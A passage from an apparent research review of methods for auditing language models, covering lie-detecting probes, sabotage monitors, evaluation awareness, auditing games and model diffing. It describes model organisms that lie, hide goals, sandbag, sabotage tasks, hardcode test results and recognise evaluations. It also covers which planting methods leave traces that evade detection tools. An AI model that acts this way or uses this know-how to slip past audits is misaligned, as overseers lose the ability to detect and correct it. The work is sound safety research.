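| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
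| Judge | The answer and the written reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two base models | 0.82 |

Detectors' performance on prompted lies poorly predicted their performance on trained lies. Of the first three detectors, the Did-You-Lie probe was slightly the worst on prompted lies and clearly the best on trained lies. Three methods are too few to support general conclusions about rankings, but accuracy dropped sharply for all of them. Part of the drop comes from thresholds that no longer fit, since Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75. The judge led partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that showed in the reasoning.

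Apollo's probe also scored 0.50 on an untrained Qwen model prompted to hide the user's gender, so it failed on this kind of lie whether or not training had instilled it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that its weaker result on the trained organisms comes from the training. Testing only prompted lies would not have revealed that weakness.

### Catching sabotage

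FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that text-only monitors have structural weaknesses and that methods using activations are more promising. The strongest evidence for this view is in *Telling FIBS* (2026), also from FAR.AI, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues. They suspected that earlier probes had failed because they lacked capacity and varied training data.

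Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In nearly all of them, the transcript alone is enough to tell which statements are false, so the labels don't depend on the model. In a typical example, an assistant gives a deceptive answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes. The probes range from linear ones to a small transformer that takes many tokens and six layers together as input.

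To check an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and run the probe $f$ on both possible replies:

$$s = f(\text{No}) - f(\text{Yes})$$

If the agent has been sabotaging its task, "No" is a lie and $s$ should be high. Subtracting the score for "Yes" removes whatever the context adds to both scores.

The agents worked on ordinary computing tasks, and in some runs they also had instructions to carry out a hidden harmful task. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' advantage was larger at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. There, one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25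 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The probes also take far less compute to run. Their performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as training data was added, up to the full dataset, which suggests earlier datasets were too small.

This is the best example so far of planted lies helping with a different safety task. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agent's written reasoning, which had helped Cooney and colleagues' judge so much, from the text monitors because future models may not reveal their plans there. The monitors also couldn't see the system prompt, whereas the activations came from a model that had the secret instructions in its context. A probe could exploit this by detecting the instructions, although flagging steps before the sabotage would lower its score because those steps count as innocent. At a false-alarm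 rate of 1% per step, an honest agent taking 100 steps would also set off at least one alarm 63% of the time if errors were independent.

### When the text gives nothing away

Activations have their clearest advantage over text when two models give the same answer and only one is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and a new one, which steers business customers towards renting processors from a fictional company called Bird Labs. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal, which was sometimes its own and sometimes another organism's. They then removed the written reasoning, so that a reader could not tell true denials from false ones.

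The transformer probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, and was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide the user's gender. For the maths sandbagger it was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal until the context shows it acting on that goal. Results from activation oracles give this some support, but if every miss can be explained by saying the model lacked the belief, it becomes hard to prove the probe wrong.

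A simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying that it lied, did about as well as the probe. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. So a text monitor can't solve this task, but an investigator who can see the model's output probabilities may not need a probe. The result was similar when models changed an exam answer after seeing a hint. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, both methods were nearly perfect.

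The probes also detected false answers that Chinese models give about politically sensitive subjects, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Nobody planted these falsehoods for the experiment, so they are closer to natural behaviour. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by reading them, so a reader without the same censorship can identify the falsehoods from the text.

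The hidden-goal tests are an imperfect stand-in for a model that deceives without reasoning about it in writing. The model organisms had learned to write out reasoning about their goals, and the researchers deleted this reasoning before running the probes. They also kept only the lies that a monitor had identified from the reasoning, so the test left out any lies that the reasoning didn't reveal. Cooney and colleagues describe this as circular, because researchers need some other way of detecting a lie to prove that a model is lying.

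The probe's success on the Bird Labs organism depended on who was asking. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, whom the model hadn't learned to steer. An auditor who used the probe only while posing as a free user would therefore miss the goal. The model may not represent the goal as its own in conversations with free users.

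### Noticing a test without saying so

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test. Developers usually check for this recognition by looking for statements such as "this is probably an evaluation" in the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute that shows the weakness of this approach. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it said unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

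Asking a model whether it is being tested puts the idea of a test into its context, so the answer doesn't show what it had noticed before. To label each prompt without asking, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. Telling the model that it wasn't being evaluated cut the symbol's rate to below 1%, which is good evidence that the symbol is related to evaluation.

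They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They compared ten linear probes, activation oracles, and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely later. All the tools came from the original model, so none had been trained on the symbol's meaning. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each tool, using activations from just before the model began to reason.

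| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because each column shows the version that did best on these four datasets. On the puzzles, the first word of the prompt ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any tool in the table. The oracle's special training added little, since the best median was 0.58 with that training switched off.

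Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting because the cues are conspicuous and the model still signals its awareness with a symbol. Failure here is discouraging for harder cases, but the organism covers only part of what an auditor cares about. It wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on no more than 20% of prompts from any safety benchmark and almost never when acting as an agent. It had mostly learned to recognise exams. The original model often remarked on the suspicious intent behind safety prompts, and those remarks were, if anything, slightly less common on prompts where the organism wrote the symbol. A tool that predicted the symbol perfectly could still miss a model that had noticed a safety test.

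## Finding hidden behaviours in auditing games

A lie detector needs a statement to check, but an auditor who receives a new model may not know what to suspect. To reproduce this problem in an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and usually also train it not to disclose the behaviour. The auditors, who may be people or AI agents, get the model, some tools and a time limit.

Games can measure a tool's uplift directly if similar auditors play with and without it. Uplift is negative if the tool distracts auditors from an answer they would have found by chatting with the model. People are badly suited to this because, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains, they can't replay a game once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Agents can play the same game any number of times, although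 they have weaknesses that people don't, such as losing track during a long investigation.

### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models. Developers often use reward models in training to score a language model's answers in place of human raters. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first learned from invented documents about 52 such errors, for example that reward models give higher scores to answers with needless decimals or film recommendations. Further training taught it to exploit most of these errors and to hide the objective, but Marks and colleagues left five errors out of this stage. A model that also exploits those five has probably learned the general objective rather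 than only a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.

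This is one of the better results for interpretability, but the conditions were favourable. The SAE in the original audit was trained on the same documents that planted the objective. Anthropic also developed its agent on this game, so the agent may win less often on a new game.

Auditors could also find the objective without using the model's activations. The model had learned not to reveal the objective when answering as the assistant, so auditors asked it to write the user's next message instead. In the original game, 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the reward model's errors. In a variant, the model continued a plain text that described an assistant's strange habits and broke off just before explaining their cause. This produced a revealing text 11.4% of the time. At that rate, 25 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one revealing text, compared with about 250 attempts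 when the model writes user messages. But the variant's prompt mentions a habit, such as putting chocolate in recipes, so the auditor must already have noticed one.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a copy of the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder not to confess. Both tricks failed almost completely on this copy. They then looked at the 20 SAE latents that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of them fired wherever the model exploited an error, whether by adding decimals or recommending a film, and also on the documents about reward models. The SAE came from the original Llama and was not trained on those documents, so the model had apparently connected its various behaviours in a way that an ordinary SAE could detect.

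It is less clear whether an auditor would have noticed. In the original Llama, the same latent fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so its usual description would have helped little. The prompts also came from the data that had taught the model to exploit the errors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues didn't run an auditing game with their copy and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team.

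### Games with innocent models

The four teams examined only one model, and it had a planted behaviour. Two other games also included benign models, to test whether auditors would wrongly flag them. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

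The result was very different when the models did hide it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also used five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. After up to 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. Once they could also train the models, they got two right, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

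Linear probes did better here than reading transcripts or varying the prompts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but they also flagged benign models with odd habits, and the auditors didn't know which signals to trust. Training a model on a single correct answer was the most useful method. It restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time, but some benign models improved as well. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers, so they don't count success with them as strong evidence. They had one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round, so they can't estimate how often any method would work.

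### Secret words

Researchers can compare more tools in smaller games. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they have it.

| Model | What it hides | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word such as "gold", which it hints at but never says | Name the word in one guess |
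| Secret instruction | An encoded order in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Describe the order in five guesses |
| User gender | Its assumption that the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) | Choose between the two |

The auditor is a small language model that receives one exchange with the target and the output of one tool. It is also told what kind of secret to look for, which makes the game much easier than a real audit.

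One of the tools is the logit lens. A language model turns its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token by multiplying them by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens does the same with an activation $a$ from an earlier layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(a)\big)$$

A word that the model suppresses before output may still show up in the middle layers. In an example from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the hidden word "smile" peaked clearly around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

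For SAEs, the problem is choosing which of many active latents to show the auditor. Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

$$\text{score} = \bar f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d}$$

where $\bar f$ is the latent's average value in the exchange and $d$ is the share of ordinary text on which it fires. A latent with an average of 2 that fires on one token in a thousand scores 13.8. One with an average of 6 that fires on half of all tokens scores only 4.2.

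On ordinary questions, both tools significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Output from the same tools generally didn't help when it came from the model before it learned the secret, so the tools were detecting something that training had added. Lists of tokens were more useful than descriptions of SAE latents, but this may not hold for other secrets, because a word or a gender is easy to express as a token.

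When the auditor asked for the secret outright, the best methods didn't use the model's activations. In prefilling, someone writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling and having the model write the user's message both succeeded over 90% of the time on the secret instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools helped less because a model can refuse a question without representing the secret in its activations. Nearly everything failed on Taboo models at first, but prefilling worked notably better when used to request the secret word in another language.

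A tool can fail to report a secret that is present in a Taboo model's activations. In Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an ordinary activation oracle named the hidden word in 94% of cases on one group of such models. An oracle trained on the secret-keeping model's own activations named it in only 35%. Oracles trained on models with other secrets reached 71%, so the loss was largely specific to the word. Simple probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so a test of whether the information is present in the activations would have missed this failure.

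Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation could uncover their models' secrets, which makes it hard to show that special tools are needed. Testing whether they are needed requires an auditor who can hold a conversation with the model.

### AuditBench

AuditBench has such an auditor and many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback.

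Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the rest on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They report in a blog post that, at this stage, the models trained on conversations confessed to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, while those trained on documents confessed on about 51%.

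They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate evasive answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it makes models confess less often. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. This is generous, because a real auditor would have to work out which guess was right. Each configuration gets 16 runs on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

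| Added to chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | The target continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | The target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | The target continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | The agent has to write each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
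| Petri | Another auditing agent supplies 50 conversations with summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees a normal answer next to one steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all of the target's responses. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques gave no improvement over chat alone.

Besides honesty steering, the white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles, and steering with a direction derived from prefilling. The next table compares the average of all five with chat alone.

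| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | SFT | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Over all 56 models, these effects cancel out almost exactly. Honesty steering accounts for much of the negative effect. The other four tools averaged about 3 points above chat alone, as calculated from the published figures. On the easiest targets (the first row), their advantage was about 11 points. It came mostly from the oracles and prefill steering, since Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from SAEs or the logit lens on any type of target.

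The best black-box tool also depended on the target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two kinds of document-trained models, but averaged only about 31% on the others. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat. An overall average hides these large differences between planting methods.

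SAEs did help in some cases. One model, trained on documents, argues against AI regulation when specific laws come up. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion.

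This was also one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools, including the filter that decides which SAE latents the agent sees. In a single planned comparison, the improvement from 1 to 8 would have about a 1.6% probability of occurring by chance, but they chose this case to illustrate what the tool can do. It shows that SAEs can point an investigation in the right direction, but gives little idea of how often they will.

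None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When the model had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different labs, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on the other.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also developed two scores based only on a tool's output. For the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the output and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour without querying the target model. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the hidden behaviour and judges whether each output either reveals it or comes close enough that a follow-up could find it. A tool passes on a given model if at least 10% of its outputs meet either condition.

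The second score measures recovery, and the difference between the agent's success with and without a tool measures uplift. Both come from the same set of models, so comparing them directly tests whether recovery predicts usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that did well when judged by their output often failed to improve the agent's results.

The gap shows that a good score doesn't guarantee uplift, even when the behaviour is planted and the tool has already been tuned on similar models. It doesn't show that the scores are worthless or that their ranking is unrelated to success. The scores covered ten procedures, counting ordinary prompting, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a very strong correlation.

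The agent often didn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. With ordinary completion, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours in document-trained models that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. When prefilling, it tended to start the model's answers with words the model would probably have used anyway. The success of scaffolding confirms that these are weaknesses of the agent more than of the techniques. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less scaffolding.

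Some tools produced misleading output, which is harder to blame on the agent. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those. Petri's summaries also misdirected agents. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage, so agents that read the summaries spent much of their effort on ideas such as self-preservation. They also questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. With the summaries, agents found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but their success on a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37.

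Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions were active, which is an obvious clue in hindsight, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Black-box evidence can also mislead. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and although Petri's summaries described this behaviour, agents mistook it for sycophancy.

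This last problem affects every score that depends on a judge who knows the answer. If 5 of a tool's 50 outputs point to the behaviour, the tool passes, because the judge only has to recognise those five. An investigator must first work out which of the 50 matter and what they have in common. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study faced the same difficulty with unknown cues in image classifiers.

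The results might be better with a different investigator. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Anthropic's earlier agent benefited from interpretability tools in the hidden-objective game. But a stronger investigator would probably also learn more from chat. Uplift could therefore rise or fall, and finding out which would require running more games.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

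Auditors often also have an earlier version of the model and can look for what has changed, which is called model diffing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods that need only the two models' answers, in this case to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, groups similar ones and summarises each group. The other method feeds the answers to a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for latents that fire more often on one model's answers, so it doesn't examine the internals of the models under audit.

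Each method produces claims such as "the new model uses more tables". A judge checks each claim on 500 new prompts. If the claim correctly identifies the model in $r$ cases, picks the wrong one in $w$, and doesn't apply in the rest, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{r + w}{500}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{r}{r + w}$$

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. On a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both detected that it gave harmful advice. The harmful-advice claim had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4% (17 prompts). Only the simpler method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

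Neither method discovered that one model assumes its user is a woman, a behaviour taken from Cywiński and colleagues' game. Both methods instead identified shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated this assumption in its answers, and they think access to its internals might have revealed it. In the original game, black-box methods identified the gender over 90% of the time, but the auditor already knew that the secret was the user's gender.

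The methods were also about equally good at describing unplanted differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both detected that the newer version used more tables. The language model reported this directly, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did compare internals. They ran the same text through a fine-tuned model and its original and subtracted one activation from the other:

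$$\Delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

An NLA can describe this difference in words, although it learned to describe only single activations. For most models with a secret word, the descriptions included that word, sometimes before the user had typed anything. However, a few words are unreliable signs of the secret. For example, the NLA mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret word.

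The audit used three models fine-tuned on bad advice of the kind that produces emergent misalignment. It compared NLAs with activation oracles and the Activation Difference Lens, which takes the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models, translates it into likely words, and also uses it to steer the model. An agent read each tool's output and described the purpose of the fine-tuning. The table shows the average grades for these descriptions on a scale of 1 to 5.

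| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports advice | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three white-box tools beat chat on every model, unlike in AuditBench. Their order is much less certain, because there are only three models and the order differs between them. The NLAs came last on average, although they had done well on a test with known answers. In that test, Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words to form an analogy, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and 80% to 87% of the NLAs' descriptions included the correct fourth word. In the audit, the descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article,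 and mentioned the subject of the bad advice only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated genre labels for the main finding, much as AuditBench's agent had overlooked relevant evidence.

The chat-only baseline could send at most five prompts to each model, which may be too few to reveal a rare behaviour. If harmful advice appears on 3.4% of ordinary prompts, as it did in Kempf and colleagues' comparison, five random prompts have a 16% chance of showing it at least once. An agent can choose prompts better than chance, but the language-model method that found the harmful advice had 1,000 pairs of answers. The table is therefore stronger evidence that activation differences are informative than that an auditor needs them, at least until someone compares the two approaches with similar budgets.

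## How the method of planting changes the result

Activation differences may be so informative partly because of how researchers fine-tune their model organisms. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) report that Slocum trained models to believe false facts to test auditing methods. The models mentioned these facts in only loosely related conversations, which made the auditing problem too easy. Two colleagues then examined the models' activations with the logit lens and found the false facts there even before anyone had asked a relevant question.

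Cloud and Slocum call this kind of training narrow because all the data concern one topic. Companies train their models on much more varied data. If narrow training leaves a trace that varied training doesn't, a tool could do well on model organisms just by detecting the trace, then fail on a model that learned the same behaviour in ordinary training.

### A constant shift in the activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for this trace in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had been trained on bad advice, six were Taboo models, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

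The researchers used the Activation Difference Lens, running each organism and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens $j$, they took the activation $h_j$ from the middle layer of both models and averaged the difference:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_x \big( h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x) \big)$$

Averaging over so many passages $x$ removes most of what depends on a particular text and leaves the constant part of the shift. Minder and colleagues translated this average difference into words with the logit lens and a related method, Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt about repeating words and records what the model would write next. For the cat lover, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training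 topic, depending on the type of organism and the model. They also steered models with the difference. When they asked the steered cat lover for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. A second agent was instead given the organisms' normal answers to the same 20 prompts. Both agents could also send their own prompts to the organism and to the model it was fine-tuned from. A judge graded their descriptions of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

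| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but the second agent lacked the kind of scaffolding that made black-box tools so successful on AuditBench. For a model with false facts, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades require specific facts. So the differences revealed the topic far more often than the details. One of the researchers reports, in the comments on an earlier post about the same work, that adding the difference to the original model made it write "scientific" documents about cakes, but without the false facts. This suggests that the trace reflects the subject and style of the training data much more than what the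 model learned to do.

### Why the shift arises

Minder and colleagues explain the shift as overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents better by representing cake all the time. To test this, they took models with false facts and replaced the part of each activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the same part from the original model:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - P\,\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}\big), \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}$$

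If the explanation is right, this should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. All three tested models got worse on the training documents, and two got better on ordinary text. The third, a small Gemma model, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing random directions had about the same effect. The results support the explanation fairly well.

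Broad chat training left little or no trace. Adapting a model to a specialist field left a partly detectable trace, weaker than that of narrow training. Minder and colleagues could still read the trace of narrow training when they compared the model organism with a version from before any chat training, so the much larger changes from chat training did not hide it.

One remedy is to make the training data less narrow. Minder and colleagues added general web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one part web text to ten parts documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal parts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. But the added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from planting the behaviour less firmly.

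### The same behaviour, planted seven ways

To separate these two effects, researchers need models that show a behaviour equally often but learned it differently. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 such models from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. They planted three harmless quirks: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

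Six of the seven training methods are post-hoc, which means that the planting comes after ordinary training has finished. They use three kinds of data, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data:

- conversations that show the quirk
- invented documents that describe it or state the false facts
- pairs of answers, one with the quirk and one without, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other

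The seventh method, integrated DPO, plants the quirk during ordinary training. OLMo's training data are public, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its original DPO stage of about 378,000 pairs, changing or adding less than 2.5% of the data. For Gemma, they ran this stage on top of the released model. The method is meant to approximate how a quirk might arise by accident. It takes about four hours on four H100 processors, whereas post-hoc training takes half an hour on one processor.

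Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. For OLMo, the rates were 23–31% for the cake facts, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. The average rate on unrelated prompts was 0.14%. They left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because another language model could often guess the OLMo versions' quirk from their ordinary answers alone.

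They tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, applying each to the difference between a model and an earlier version without the quirk. For the oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the quirk had to guess it from the tool's output. For the two lenses, a judge that did know the quirk picked the relevant tokens from the top 100, and the score is the total probability of those tokens. The next table shows logit-lens scores for the OLMo submarine models.

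| Planting method | Shows the quirk | Score, last layer | Score, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |
| Answer pairs | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| Conversations and unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Answer pairs and unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |

In the last layer, the logit lens's highest score is 20 times its lowest, although all five models mention submarines about equally often. Someone who tested it on only one of these models could conclude that it works well or that it barely works, depending on the model. The choice of layer matters just as much, because the model with the highest score in the last layer has the lowest score one layer earlier.

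The ranking of the training methods also changed from quirk to quirk, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were less readable than those trained on examples adapted from existing datasets. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are probably real. But Szablewski and colleagues had the resources to run this check only on the cake models, where the tools did poorly anyway.

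They also couldn't confirm that mixing in unrelated data reliably hides a quirk. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, the mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they kept the strength of the behaviour constant, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Integrated training and distillation

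Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering with almost every quirk on both base models. The logit lens was an exception on Italian food. Distillation, which trains a clean model (the student) on the answers of a model that has the quirk (the teacher), also reduced readability. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 students, pairing each Gemma student with an OLMo teacher or the reverse, and matched how often teacher and student showed the quirk.

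| Models | Average accuracy with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Directly trained with integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc models are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student is trained only on the teacher's answers, in which the quirk appears within the teacher's usual way of writing. Integrated DPO may work for a similar reason, since the altered examples are a tiny part of a varied dataset.

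However, distillation doesn't always make a quirk hard to find. Oracles did particularly well on students whose teachers showed the quirk only because they were prompted to. Some of these students also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts, which may have made it easier to find.

All the tools did best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk. On the conversation-trained submarine model, the logit lens scored 0.687 in the last layer with this comparison and about 0.00001 without it. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models, but a behaviour that arose gradually may already be present in the version they choose for comparison. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, from the same project, similarly found that an activation oracle trained on a model that already has an unwanted behaviour becomes unreliable at detecting that behaviour in other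 models.

### Why the main comparison omits SAEs

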